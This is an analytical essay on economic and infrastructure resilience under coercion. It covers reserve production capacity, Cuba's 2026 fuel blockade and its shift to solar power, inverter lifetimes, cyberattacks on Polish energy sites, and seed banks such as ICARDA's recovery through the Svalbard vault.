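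In early 2021, ingredients of one vaccine contaminated a batch of another, enough for up to 15 million doses. Federal inspectors found poor cleaning and inadequately trained staff, and production stopped for several months. The government ended its contract with the manufacturer that November. Congressional investigators reported in May 2022 that the company's quality failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

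The building was there when the emergency came, but the factory had little experience of production on that scale and had to hire and train many people quickly. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (Kancs, 2026) distinguishes nominal spare capacity from capacity that a country can use at once, which may also require specialised workers, tools, testing facilities and regulatory approval. A contract for a ready plant can pay for nominal capacity without securing usable capacity. But making two new vaccines in one building was unusually hard, so a reserve plant that only had to repeat a familiar product might do better.

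### Cash in Sweden

Cash is a rare example of an older service that a country has kept in everyday use alongside its automated replacement. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote without a network connection and then spend it. In surveys by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, the share of people who had used cash for their latest shop purchase fell from about four in ten in 2010 to about one in ten by the early 2020s.

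Since 2021 Swedish law has required the largest banks to provide cash services across the country, so that almost everyone can withdraw money within 25 kilometres of home. The law did not require shops to accept cash, and in 2025 most could still refuse it, although a government inquiry had proposed in late 2024 that sellers of essential goods should have to take it. A rule that covers only banks keeps cash available even as fewer places accept it.

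A shop can't rely on cash alone if its other systems depend on software. In July 2021 a ransomware attack on Kaseya, an American software company, disabled the tills of Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain. Coop closed most of its 800 or so stores, so even customers with cash could not buy food there. Cash sales had a hidden dependence on the tills, and a price list, a paper receipt book and a lockable drawer would have removed much of it. Cash machines and the vans that fill them also need power and fuel, so a town would have to hold enough notes locally and keep them circulating.

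### Why competition removes the slower method

A shop that took 5 per cent of its bread from the hand bakery would pay an average of €1.05 a loaf, while a rival that bought only automatic bread would pay €1. Grocers often earn only a few cents on each euro of sales, so this difference could eliminate the shop's profit. Customers have little reason to pay more, because the whole town benefits from the reserve whoever buys the bread. If the council made every shop take the same 5 per cent, none could undercut the others this way, and a loaf would cost about 5 cents more.

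Weapons makers face a similar problem. Stone reports that at a meeting with Pentagon officials in April 2022, one chief executive worried about being left with warehouses of unsellable missiles when the war in Ukraine ended. According to TweakTown, Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon procurement, told a Senate committee that the United States could not make more Stinger missiles within the next couple of years because the government had not paid to maintain production capacity.

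The Army's later spending was not much steadier. HigherGov's *Stinger Mods* shows the Stinger's main procurement budget at zero in 2021, $304 million in 2022, $0.3 million in 2023 and $506 million in the 2026 request. Few suppliers would keep specialists on the payroll through those years. A multiyear contract would give them more certainty, but the Pentagon had decided against one for five weapons, including the Stinger. Officials told GAO that demand was uncertain and that some older programmes did not have long enough left to benefit. Foreign orders had lowered the cost of each missile, and HigherGov attributes a higher unit cost in 2026 to their absence. However, a September 2025 contract extends production through 2031, according to Army Recognition's *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air-defense resilience*.

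American metal producers were closing during a recession in the early 1980s. From 1982 the US government paid domestic furnace operators to turn its stockpiled chromium and manganese ore into ferroalloys, the form in which steelmakers use these metals. It covered the cost with surplus materials from the stockpile. The National Research Council's *Stockpile History* (2008) reports that the programme upgraded nearly 1.4 million tons of chromium ore and 1 million tons of manganese ore between 1984 and 1994. The operators got a decade of orders, and the government got a stock that needed less processing in an emergency. But this kind of payment lasts only as long as there is ore to upgrade and surplus to sell. After that, the operators need ordinary customers or another subsidy.

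### Olson's case against protecting production

In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a country may withstand a blockade better if it has not protected its production from foreign competition in peacetime. Jon Murphy summarises the argument on Econlib. Britain imported much of its food before both world wars and left a lot of land as pasture. When Germany attacked its shipping, farmers ploughed up the grass and planted crops. Germany had protected its farmers and was already using its land intensively, so it had little spare land to bring into use.

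The method works because crops feed far more people per hectare than livestock and, as the New Zealand estimates showed, take much less fuel. A country with many cows can therefore cut its need for land and fuel by changing what its people eat. Armies also ration and substitute when supplies run short. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base* describes how American units in Korea rationed ammunition in 1952 until new production caught up, and how the Pentagon later altered nuclear-tipped cruise missiles to meet a shortage in the air campaign over Kosovo.

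An Econlib reader objected that a country already growing all its own food would need no reserve of pasture. Murphy replied that bad weather, conscription or enemy action can still cut the harvest, and then spare land matters. The comparison with Germany is also weaker than it looks, because German farms lost workers, horses and imported fertiliser during the First World War, so their output might have fallen under any peacetime policy.

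Those losses show where Olson's argument depends on who controls the inputs. Germany could sink British ships, but it did not control Britain's ploughs, seed or tractor factories, and many ships still got through with food and American machinery. Kancs represents a country's effective supply as

Q = D + A × F,

where D is domestic output, F is what foreign suppliers could provide and A, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that the country can actually get. Take a country that normally produces 40 units of food and imports 60. If a blockade halves its imports, supply falls to 70 units, and ploughing that raises domestic output by half brings it back to 90. If the coercer stops all imports and also withholds the fuel and parts needed for ploughing, supply falls to 40 at best. It would be 20 if half the existing farm work stopped as well.

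American rubber in the Second World War was a harder case than wheat, because the substitute needed a new industry. In an Econlib post, the economist David Henderson cites research by Alexander Field, who found that Japan's conquests cut the United States off from 97 per cent of its natural rubber. The government had already begun stockpiling rubber and developing a synthetic version, though Field blames the responsible official, Jesse Jones, for slowing both. Synthetic rubber eventually filled most of the gap. The United States still had the oil, steel and chemical engineers it needed to make synthetic rubber. A coercer that also supplied those could have stopped its production.

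Olson's argument therefore still applies to a coercer of this kind, but only for substitutes whose inputs the target already controls. It counts against the hand bakery. If a denial happens once in 50 years on average, the town will have spent about €18 million on hand-made bread for each denial. Most households could bake flatbread or cook porridge instead if they had grain and fuel, so the money might be better spent on a local mill and a store of wheat. The case for paying to keep production running is stronger for the waterworks. Residents could boil river water for a while, but they would struggle to carry enough for 40,000 people and a hospital, and the operator may control the fuel they need to boil it.

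## Electricity generated under local control

With solar panels, the town's waterworks would not need the operator's diesel or power line. But most solar installations lack the equipment to keep the pumps running once the operator cuts the line.

### What it takes to run without the grid

Panels produce direct current, while pumps and household appliances mostly run on alternating current, which in Europe has a frequency of 50 cycles a second. An *inverter* converts direct current to alternating current. Most inverters follow the grid: they measure its voltage and frequency and feed in current in step with it. When the grid fails, they have nothing to follow, and safety rules also require them to switch off, usually within a couple of seconds. Otherwise a few roofs could keep a street's wires live while a repair crew was working on them, or let the voltage drift far enough to damage appliances.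 A town with panels on every roof can therefore lose all its electricity when the grid fails, even on a sunny day.

To run separately from the outside grid, the town needs at least one machine that sets the voltage and frequency for the rest. This can be a diesel generator, a hydro turbine or a *grid-forming* inverter with a battery. The town also needs a switch that disconnects its wires from the outside grid, because otherwise the region's demand would overload the town's few machines and they would shut down. The operator owns the substation, so the council would need its own switch on the town's side.

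A town disconnected from the grid has to match its own supply to demand from moment to moment. One cloud or one pump has little effect on a large grid, but in such a town a cloud can remove half the solar power within a minute, and a pump motor may briefly draw five times its running current as it starts. A battery can cover both, but if it is too small the whole system may shut down.

A local system that has shut down may need electricity to restart. A steam power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any, and most wind turbines need some too. A battery can restart a local system after a complete shutdown, unless the battery has run flat and its controls have switched it off. The council could keep a small generator solely for restarts.

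Storage has to cover nights and dark weeks as well as clouds. The waterworks needed 750 litres of diesel a day for its survival minimum, enough for an ordinary generator to produce about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh). In northern Europe, a 1,000-kilowatt solar array might produce 4,000 kWh on a good summer day but only 1,000 on a dull winter one. On the winter day, the generators would have to burn about 455 litres to supply the other 1,500 kWh. Ninety such days would use 41,000 litres, so the town's 90,000-litre tank would last two winters. With an array two and a half times as large, the town could manage without diesel on a typical dull day. It could also do most of its pumping around midday and store the water in a raised tank, which outlasts any battery and contains no electronics.

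Control software can be a hidden input. Some inverters must contact the manufacturer's server before anyone can change a setting or renew a permission. The council could look for such dependencies by disconnecting from the grid and the internet and running the waterworks for a week.

### Cuba since January 2026

Cuba has had to generate electricity with very little imported fuel since January 2026. It needs about 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces 40 per cent of that, according to IPS Noticias. Venezuela had been sending about 35,000 barrels a day, but the shipments stopped after US troops seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. On 29 January President Trump signed an order authorising tariffs on countries that supplied Cuba with oil, even indirectly, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Establishes New Cuba Sanctions Authority, Including Secondary Sanctions Risk*.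 Mexico's shipments then stopped too. *US escalates economic campaign against Cuba and targets China-based suppliers* (Amiri, 2026) says the aim is to force political change in Havana.

A Russian tanker brought Cuba 740,000 barrels of crude at the end of March, enough to cover the country's daily shortfall of about 60,000 barrels for roughly 12 days. By May the energy minister was saying that the country had no diesel, fuel oil or reserves (MyJoyOnline's *Cuba has run out of diesel and fuel oil*). In October, Cuba's ambassador in Moscow said that the cargo had eased the power cuts for about two weeks and that no other crude tanker had arrived all year (Pena, 2026, *Cuban Ambassador Reveals Limits of Russian Oil Aid*).

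The cut-off is incomplete because the United States itself sells Cuba some fuel. It exported 343,000 barrels there in September, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026). That is about 11,000 barrels a day, or a fifth of the shortfall.

Engines that burn diesel and fuel oil normally generate about 40 per cent of Cuba's electricity, but in June they were all idle. Large thermal plants that burn Cuban crude generate another 40 per cent. They still had fuel, but 10 of their 16 units were out of service because of breakdowns or maintenance, according to ABC Color's *El mayor apagón de este domingo en Cuba dejará sin corriente* (2026). Cuban crude is heavy and high in sulphur, so the plants need frequent repairs, which the government has often postponed for lack of money.

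Cuba's power cuts were already severe before the oil stopped. The daily shortfall averaged 1,531 megawatts (MW) in 2025, so the cut-off explains only part of the later shortages. *Cuba Sets New Blackout Record as Power Deficit Exceeds 2,400 MW* (Gomez, 2026) reports a record shortfall of 2,411 MW on 4 August 2026. Diario Libre's *Cuba sufre nuevo apagón generalizado* (2026) counted the collapse of the whole grid on 6 July as the eighth since late 2024, and another followed in September.

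The latest figures are slightly better than August's. On 30 November the utility cut power somewhere in the country during all 24 hours, and the shortfall peaked at 1,821 MW. For the evening of 1 December it expected to have 1,058 MW available, 38 per cent of the 2,780 MW demand.

### How much of Cuba's electricity is solar

Cuba had about 280 MW of solar capacity at the end of 2024. By November 2026 it had 1,418 MW in 144 solar parks, according to ACN's *Inauguró Díaz-Canel moderno sistema de almacenamiento de energía*, and the government expected to pass 1,500 MW by the end of the year. Few countries have added solar power so quickly relative to their size.

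Published figures for solar power's contribution range from 10 per cent to more than 20. The energy minister said in April that all renewables together had grown from about 3 per cent of the electricity mix at the start of 2025 to about 10 per cent at the end. Diario Libre attributes the same 10 per cent to the solar parks alone. ACN reports a more recent figure of 21.4 per cent of the country's generation, again for all renewables. Valora Analitik's *Cuba recibe parte de su energía del socio menos pensado* (2026) credits the solar parks with about a fifth, although renewables also include power from sugar-cane waste, rivers and wind.

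These figures don't measure how much of people's demand solar power meets, but the utility's daily reports provide enough data for a rough estimate. The table combines figures from CiberCuba's *Más oscuridad para Cuba* (2026) and TV Yumurí's *Estiman 1940 MW de afectación para el pico del jueves*. The estimate assumes that all other sources supply as much on average as they do in the early morning and evening, when solar parks produce almost nothing, and that average demand is midway between the morning and evening figures.

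| | Late May 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar parks' output in a day | 3,829 MWh | 3,824 MWh |
| Highest solar power at midday | 480 MW | 595 MW |
| Supply from other sources | about 1,130 MW | 790–910 MW |
| Demand, early morning to evening peak | 2,700–3,250 MW | 2,120–2,820 MW |
| Solar share of electricity supplied | 12% | 16% |
| Solar share of electricity demanded | 5% | 6% |

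Solar's share of supply rose by a third between the two days because the other plants produced less electricity, while the solar parks produced no more than before. The same effect helps explain how renewables could reach 21.4 per cent when the government's target for the end of the year was 15 per cent. If a town lost most of its supply, the share from its own panels would jump in the same way, but the panels would not power any more pumps.

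The parks also produce much less than they could. October's daily output equals 2.7 hours at full capacity, although Cuban sunshine should allow four or more. The energy minister admitted in April that the country was using only half its solar capacity, according to 14ymedio's *Por falta de baterías, Cuba solo usa el 50% de su potencia* (2026). With so few thermal units running, the grid cannot absorb sudden changes in solar power, and much of it goes to waste. A small town relying on solar power would have the same problem when a cloud passed.

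Batteries should reduce this waste. Cuba's first 50 MW system started in July 2026, when it equalled 3.6 per cent of solar capacity. A second opened in Havana on 26 November and a third in the eastern province of Holguín on 3 December. A provincial official said the third would let solar parks work at 90 to 100 per cent of capacity, up from 50 to 70 (Radio Ciudad del Mar's *Asiste Díaz-Canel a inauguración de Sistema de Almacenamiento de Energía* (2026)). Together the three can deliver 150 MW, so they may save a lot of midday power but will do little to reduce the evening shortfall of about 1,750 MW.

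### Who has power and who does not

By July, power cuts lasted 24 hours in Havana and could exceed 70 hours inland. In August many people had about one hour of electricity a day, according to WPLG's *Cubans turn to solar to keep lights on during fuel blockade* (2026). Luxury hotels and government sites still had their own electricity supply, which angered people in neighbourhoods without power.

Some Cuban households and businesses bought their own power systems. An 80-year-old woman in Playa, a wealthier part of Havana, got panels and a battery for around $4,000, which her daughter in Chile paid. La Campana, an events venue, spent $10,000 on a system that replaced the grid and a noisy generator. 14ymedio's *El Estado cubano consigue sus paneles solares con Pekín* (2026) reports that when the national grid collapsed in September, guests at a party there learned of it only when they left.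 Most Cubans can't afford such systems. The Cuban economist Ricardo Torres told Paddison, in *As the US starves it of oil*, that many struggle to pay for food and that the average person had probably seen no benefit from the solar programme.

The government has directed some equipment towards services close to the survival minimum. Soha's *Thần tốc phát triển, Cuba vừa đạt được kỳ tích lớn* reports President Miguel Díaz-Canel as saying that 99 per cent of polyclinics, 47 per cent of hospitals and 72 per cent of banks have solar power. Solar energy also drives 646 public water supply pumps, and the government wants water pumping to be independent of the grid by early 2027. The percentages count buildings, and a hospital with panels may still need far more power than the panels produce.

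China has donated 10,000 small systems in two batches. Each system in the second batch can deliver 3.6 kilowatts and store about 14.3 kWh, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face aux États-Unis, la Chine vole au secours de Cuba* (2026). That could run a 100-watt load, such as a few lamps and a small refrigerator, for almost six days without sun. The 5,000 systems in this batch total only 18 MW, which is very little on a national scale, but each can keep one clinic or home running through a blackout.

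Other home systems make the shortage worse for the neighbours. An inverter-charger fills a battery from the grid while the power is on and supplies the house during a blackout. Without solar panels, the battery is a finite stock that only the grid can refill. In Cubadebate's *¿Cuba incentiva tecnologías que extraen energía del SEN en vez de aliviarlo?* (2026), the Cuban specialist Luis Gutiérrez Urdaneta proposes ending tax breaks for inverter-chargers and favouring systems that feed power into the grid. A hybrid system is the most useful of these for the town, because it can feed the grid in normal times and run alone when the grid fails. A system that only feeds the grid would help the country until the next collapse, when it would shut down too.

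### The United States blocked fuel but not panels

Nearly all the new equipment came from China, and the United States did not stop the shipments. China's exports of solar panels to Cuba grew from about $3 million in 2023 to $117 million in 2025. After the oil cut-off began, 200 containers of Chinese solar equipment arrived in a single delivery in September 2026. Cuba is therefore a test of what happens when a coercer denies fuel to a country that can still import generating equipment. It offers much less evidence about what happens when the coercer also denies replacement equipment.

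Even the United States exported solar cells and modules to Cuba, mostly to private buyers. These exports were worth $6.3 million between January and July 2026, up from about $0.5 million in all of 2025. Most of this equipment was also made in China, according to Valora Analitik. China's own sales over the same seven months were $19.5 million, which is 83 per cent less than in all of 2025 and about 71 per cent less than in an average seven months of that year. Cuba's government is short of money, so the drop does not necessarily mean that anyone blocked the trade.

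Washington has since given itself the power to block it. An order of 1 May allows sanctions on foreign companies that operate in Cuba's energy sector. On 5 November the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, extended this to four more sectors, including electronics and technology, in its *Determination Pursuant to Section 2(a)(i)(A) of Executive Order 14404* (2026). Diaz Trade Law's *OFAC Extends Cuba Sector Sanctions Risk To Electronics, Manufacturing, Marine, And Technology* (2026) explains that listing a sector does not by itself sanction anyone, since officials must still name each company. The two China-based companies named that day were accused of supplying weapons and surveillance equipment, not solar panels. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also confirms that Americans may keep making port payments for trade OFAC already permits. Even so, a battery maker might now hesitate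 to take a Cuban contract.

Kevin Cashman, an economist at the Transition Security Project, a research organisation, estimated in April that Cuba could get about 93 per cent of its electricity from renewables for $8 billion. It would then no longer need to import oil or gas for power, which he describes as breaking the main external lever of US coercion. Reaching 100 per cent would cost another $11 billion. Cuba has no obvious way to raise even the first $8 billion. If it did, it would depend on Chinese factories for equipment, and whoever could stop or withhold their deliveries would gain the leverage. That leverage would take years to have an effect, because installed panels keep working after deliveries stop, unlike generators that run out of fuel.

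### Generators that outsiders can reach

Someone who can send commands to a generator can stop it without waiting for it to wear out. In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and some other countries. Their screens displayed a message that use was not allowed there and that owners should contact their supplier. The cause was a commercial dispute over who could sell Deye's inverters in the American market. Reuters covered the case in May 2025 but could not establish how many inverters had stopped. The owners had sunshine, working panels and undamaged inverters, but they needed Deye's permission or a different inverter to use their solar power.

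This dispute was over sales rights, and the manufacturer made no political demand. But it shows that a company can cut people off from electricity they generate on their own roofs. If the town bought a thousand inverters of one make, it could lose them all at once, so it would be safer to buy several makes and keep all the inverters off the internet.

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity team, describes the objective as purely destructive. The attackers damaged controllers and communications equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Local grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels continued to generate electricity.

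The attackers' access might have let them interrupt generation too. CERT Polska found that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid, because they were a small part of it. A town that depended on one of these farms would have no larger grid to absorb the loss. The farms also had a live grid to follow throughout, so the attack does not show whether they could have run alone.

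Generation continued, but recovery was difficult. Substations of this kind usually have no staff, and some of the damaged controllers could no longer start. The attackers had also changed settings on other devices to slow repairs. Someone therefore had to restore or replace equipment before remote control could resume, much as Ukrainian distributors had to after the 2015 attack. A farm with a trained person nearby and a spare controller would recover from such damage more easily.

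The same campaign hit two plants that produce both heat and electricity. At the larger one, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked the attempt to destroy data. The smaller one supplies heat to 50,000 residents, about the size of the example town. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that a steam turbine and a water treatment system there shut down. The operators, who were on site and knew the plant, reacted quickly enough that the outage was short and nobody lost heating.

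### How long the equipment lasts

The town's generators will age even if they run independently and nobody outside controls them. Solar panels typically lose about half a per cent of their output a year and often work for 25 to 30 years or longer. Inverters and good lithium batteries usually last 10 to 15 years, while lead-acid batteries may need replacing after five. The system will therefore usually stop working because an inverter or battery has failed, not because the panels have.

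The next table shows what happens to a new solar installation with many small inverters if no replacements ever arrive. It assumes that inverters last 12 years on average and that about two thirds fail between years 9 and 15. The last column adds one spare for each inverter and assumes spares do not age in storage.

| Years after the last delivery | What the panels could still produce | Output with the original inverters | Output with one spare for each |
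|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 | 95% | 71% | 95% |
| 15 | 93% | 15% | 91% |
| 20 | 90% | less than 1% | 75% |
| 25 | 88% | 0% | 36% |

Output stays high for most of a decade and then collapses, because the town bought all its inverters at the same time. Buying a few each year would spread out the failures and give earlier warning. Cuba built most of its solar parks in 2025 and 2026, so if deliveries ended now, most of their inverters might fail between about 2034 and 2041. Since Cuba uses only about half its capacity, it could at first lose some inverters without losing much electricity.

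If the town's solar installation starts with twice the output needed for the survival minimum, its output would fall to that minimum shortly before year 12 without spare inverters and in year 23 with them. In the earlier calculation of an endless denial, a 90-day stock removed about 1 per cent of the expected loss. A solar installation that fully replaced the service for 12 years would remove 45 per cent, and one that did so for 23 years would remove 68 per cent, so keeping spare inverters would greatly reduce the leverage gained by denying the service.

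Batteries are harder to keep in reserve, since they age even if nobody uses them. A town that has lost its batteries can still pump water by day if some other machine can set the voltage and frequency. It could also run simple direct-current pumps straight from the panels, without batteries or inverters. Neither method can power a hospital at night. A town with a suitable river might supply that power from a small hydro plant, which can last 50 years or more if someone maintains its bearings and seals.

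Average lifetimes also assume ordinary maintenance, and Cuba's older power stations show how much faster equipment can fail without it. The capacity available from the large thermal plants fell from 2,548 MW in 2022 to 1,993 MW in 2024, or nearly 12 per cent a year. By late May 2026 the most powerful of them, Antonio Guiteras, had broken down nine or ten times that year. Cuba also imported 72,420 generating sets between 2004 and 2020, yet official statistics counted only 1,527 active in 2021, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of machine. Age, poor fuel, lack of money and the long-standing US embargo all contributed, so the decline does not isolate the effect of blocked spare parts. However, the thermal plants deteriorated even while they had fuel, and their decline is the closest the Cuban case comes to a test of equipment denial.

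Local generation is long-lived equipment. Sunlight is renewable, but the inverter eventually fails, and a town that can replace its fan or fuses still can't make its power transistors. To count as regenerative capacity, the system would have to include a way of making such parts or use a simpler design that works without them.

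## Seed banks and saved seed

Seed is the clearest case of a reserve that replaces what it uses. A wheat plant makes all of its own parts, which no solar installation can do. It builds them from carbon in the air and water and minerals in the soil, using energy from sunlight, and every grain carries the instructions for the next plant. This is close to the closure of matter, energy and information that the NASA team wanted for its lunar factory. Farming still depends on land, people who know the work and usually fuel for machinery.

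### From a packet to a national planting

A farmer who sows 150 kilograms of wheat on a hectare might harvest 3,000 kilograms. Replanting the hectare takes 5 per cent of the crop and leaves the rest to eat or sell. If each of the town's 40,000 people eats 200 kilograms of wheat a year, the town needs about 2,800 hectares and 420 tonnes of seed, which would feed it for 19 days if eaten instead of sown.

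Seed banks hold far smaller amounts. When Soviet scientists prepared a collection for evacuation in 1941, they packed 100 grains of each cereal sample for the staff to carry, according to Loskutov's *Wartime activities of the Vavilov Institute* (2021). A hundred grains of wheat weigh about 4 grams. The table shows how much seed they could produce if farmers sowed each entire harvest. New Zealand's usual yield of about 9 tonnes a hectare corresponds to the faster rate.

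| Harvest | Seed if each sowing returns 20 times as much | Seed if each sowing returns 60 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 g | 240 g |
| 2 | 1.6 kg | 14 kg |
| 3 | 32 kg | 864 kg |
| 4 | 640 kg | 52 tonnes |
| 5 | 13 tonnes | 3,110 tonnes |
| 6 | 256 tonnes | 187,000 tonnes |
| 7 | 5,120 tonnes | |
| 8 | 102,400 tonnes | |

Planting the 117,000 hectares of wheat that could feed New Zealand would take about 17,600 tonnes of seed. At the faster rate, the sixth harvest would supply enough for national planting in the seventh season. At a third of the usual yield, the country would need three times the land and about 52,700 tonnes of seed, delaying national planting until the ninth season. Wide spacing or a second crop each year could speed up the early rounds of seed multiplication, but one bad summer could wipe out that progress.

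Starting with more seed saves most of this time. If farmers already grow a variety on a twentieth of the land required, one harvest gives enough seed for all of it, provided they keep the whole harvest for sowing. A factory that doubled its capacity every year would take more than four years to grow twentyfold. A country that ploughs up pasture in an emergency, as Britain did, must take the extra seed from a harvest it also needs for food, but it can expand its wheat area by half by keeping only 7.5 per cent of the crop as seed.

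### Keeping seed alive

The seeds of cereals, beans, peas and most vegetables survive drying and freezing, and some may stay alive for hundreds of years, according to a practical guide from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. Moisture and warmth shorten their lives. The plant scientists Ellis and Roberts fitted an equation to this decline in 1980. For barley, it puts the number of days T in which the share of living seeds falls from about 98 to 85 per cent at

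log₁₀ T = 9.983 − 5.896 log₁₀ m − 0.040t − 0.000428t²,

where m is the seed's moisture as a percentage of its weight and t is the temperature in degrees Celsius.

| Moisture | At 25°C | At 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7 to 8 months | 7 years |
| 6% | 37 years | about 400 years |

The 400-year figure for barley is an extrapolation, because nobody has stored the seed that long under these conditions. *Genebank standards*, from CGIAR, a network of international farm research centres, has more cautious estimates, but these are still over a century for many crops at about 5 per cent moisture and 5°C. An Arctic experiment should eventually provide better evidence. Researchers will test identical samples of 14 crops every ten years for a century, starting in 2030, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*.

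In the barley example, halving the seed's moisture multiplies its life by about 60, while cooling it by 20 degrees multiplies it by only about 11. Drying is therefore useful for a town that may lose its electricity, because dry seed in a sealed jar needs no power. A bank that relies on cold rooms is more vulnerable to a power cut. In 2006 a typhoon flooded a Philippine seed bank and cut off its electricity, ruining some 70 per cent of the collection, according to Grist's *The doomsday seed vault in Svalbard just added thousands of climate-hardy crops* (2025).

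Even well-kept seed eventually dies, so banks regrow it. The FAO's rule is to do this when viability falls to 85 per cent, or lower for some species, and ECPGR's *Crop-specific genebank standards for orthodox seeds* (2023) repeats the rule for European banks. A traditional variety is often a mixture of slightly different plants, and if a bank waits too long, the types that store badly will be missing from the next generation.

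Regrowing takes little land. Staff in besieged Leningrad sowed about 200 varieties on 250 square metres, and at that density 30,000 samples would fit on about four hectares, not counting paths. The labour is harder to find. Someone has to sow, harvest, thresh, clean, test, dry and label each sample separately, and a mistake may go unnoticed until someone opens the packet years later. Drying also takes local judgement. The usual rule is to dry seed slowly at 5 to 20°C, but ECPGR's *Maize Crop specific standards* (2025) recommends 35°C for freshly picked maize ears, because fungi can ruin damp ears that dry too slowly.

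Wheat and barley mostly pollinate themselves, so different varieties can grow side by side. Maize and faba beans cross with their neighbours, so a seed bank has to use distance, hand pollination or cages to keep varieties distinct. One seed bank in Lebanon has 240 cages for such crops and puts bumblebees in 200 of them as pollinators.

### The Aleppo collection

That bank belongs to ICARDA, an international research centre for farming in dry regions, which used to keep its seed near Aleppo in Syria. Its 141,000 samples included traditional varieties and wild relatives of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas, some of which have probably disappeared from the fields. From 2008 ICARDA sent duplicates to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway built inside an Arctic mountain and keeps at −18°C. More than 100,000 samples were there when war broke out in Syria in March 2011. Staff sent another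 14,363 between 2012 and January 2014, bringing the total to 116,476, or 83 per cent of the collection. They also sent Turkey 13,939 samples that had no other duplicate.

In 2015 the cold store at ICARDA's seed bank near Aleppo still worked, but staff could not use the land around it to replenish the seed, according to Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow*. Without that land, the bank had become a finite stock. ICARDA moved its work to Lebanon and Morocco and withdrew its duplicate seed from the Svalbard vault, the first withdrawal made there to rebuild a lost collection.

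| Year of withdrawal | Samples to Lebanon | Samples to Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All three | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

*ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (Svalbard Global Seed Vault, 2017) reports that the first seed arrived in time for sowing that November. From 2016 the two stations regrew more than 30,000 samples a year. They sent the first fresh duplicates, about 15,000, to Svalbard in February 2017 and had returned 71,229 by October 2019. The vault held 100,931 samples from ICARDA by February 2022 (CGIAR, *Svalbard ‘doomsday’ vault receives additional ICARDA seed samples*). By the end of 2025 it held 124,658, more than before the withdrawals.

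ICARDA's head of genetic resources told Syria's state news agency that the centre had lost all its original samples to destruction and looting at the site (SANA, *تأهيل بنك "إيكاردا" الوراثي في سوريا*, 2026). But because of the duplicates, no more than 2,000 samples are missing altogether.

This is probably the best evidence that a living reserve can recover from the loss of its main store. But the rescue depended on open borders. The seed had to travel from Syria to Norway, then to Lebanon and Morocco, and then north again. Ola Westengen, a former coordinator of the vault's operations, told Mongabay's *Through war, wildfire and pandemic, the world's seed vaults hold strong* (2020) that nobody smuggled it out and "everything was by the book". If Syria or its neighbours had refused the shipments, the duplicates would have been useless to ICARDA or would never have existed.

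The vault also does not grow seed. Its packets were too small to share with farmers or breeders, so they would have stayed in the freezer if ICARDA had not had somewhere to sow them. ICARDA already owned a station in Lebanon, and Morocco's national farm research institute offered it a site. Donors paid for the new buildings and the regrowing, and some of the work will continue until at least 2030. More recently, a Swedish laboratory had to dry and pack seed that Sudanese staff had saved from their country's civil war before it could enter the vault.

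A duplicate abroad therefore protects seed against bombs and looters, but not against a coercer that controls the border. The samples remain the depositor's property and only the depositor can withdraw them (Asdal 2025, *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*), so the town could not withdraw any of ICARDA's wheat. It would need a second store within reach. Ukraine has used both kinds of store. It moved 51,000 of its 154,300 samples to the west of the country, where a permanent backup centre opened in late 2025, and in 2026 it sent 773 samples to Svalbard, its first wartime deposit there (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*).

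### When saved seed disappoints

Much of the maize and vegetable seed on sale is hybrid. A breeder crosses two inbred lines, and the offspring are uniform and often far more productive than either parent. Seed saved from them combines the parents' genes in new ways, so the next crop is uneven and usually smaller. The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out the loss in 1922. If the hybrid yields F, its inbred parents yield P on average, and there are n of them, the next generation yields

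F − (F − P)/n.

Suppose a maize hybrid yields 10 tonnes a hectare and its two parents yield 4 each. Seed saved from the hybrid would yield 7 tonnes. In theory the yield falls no further, as long as the plants cross freely and the farmer saves seed from many of them. A town cut off from new hybrid seed would lose nearly a third of its maize crop rather than all of it. Some hybrid onions and carrots are worse for saving seed, because breeders use lines that make no pollen and the offspring may make none either. Most wheat, barley, peas and lentils are not hybrids and breed true, which makes them a safer basis for a reserve.

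Breeders could also make seed impossible to reuse. In 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a method of making a crop's seeds sterile, though no company has ever sold it. The law already restricts the replanting of some seed. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a farmer had infringed a patent by replanting the offspring of patented soybeans. Larger farms in the European Union owe the breeder a fee when they replant protected varieties of wheat, barley or potatoes.

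Farmers in a famine would probably ignore a patent that barred them from saving seed. The patent does its harm earlier, because farmers who have bought new seed every year may have no equipment for cleaning seed, nowhere dry to keep it and no practice in choosing which plants to save it from.

Bought seed often comes with other dependencies. In north-eastern Syria most of it comes from Turkey, China or the Americas, and farmers have to buy it again each year and use it with fertiliser and pesticides, according to Syria Direct's *بذور في مواجهة القنابل* (2026). Khunaf Shammo, who co-founded a project there that multiplies local vegetable seed and gives it away, says industrial seed creates dependency and copes worse with heat and drought.

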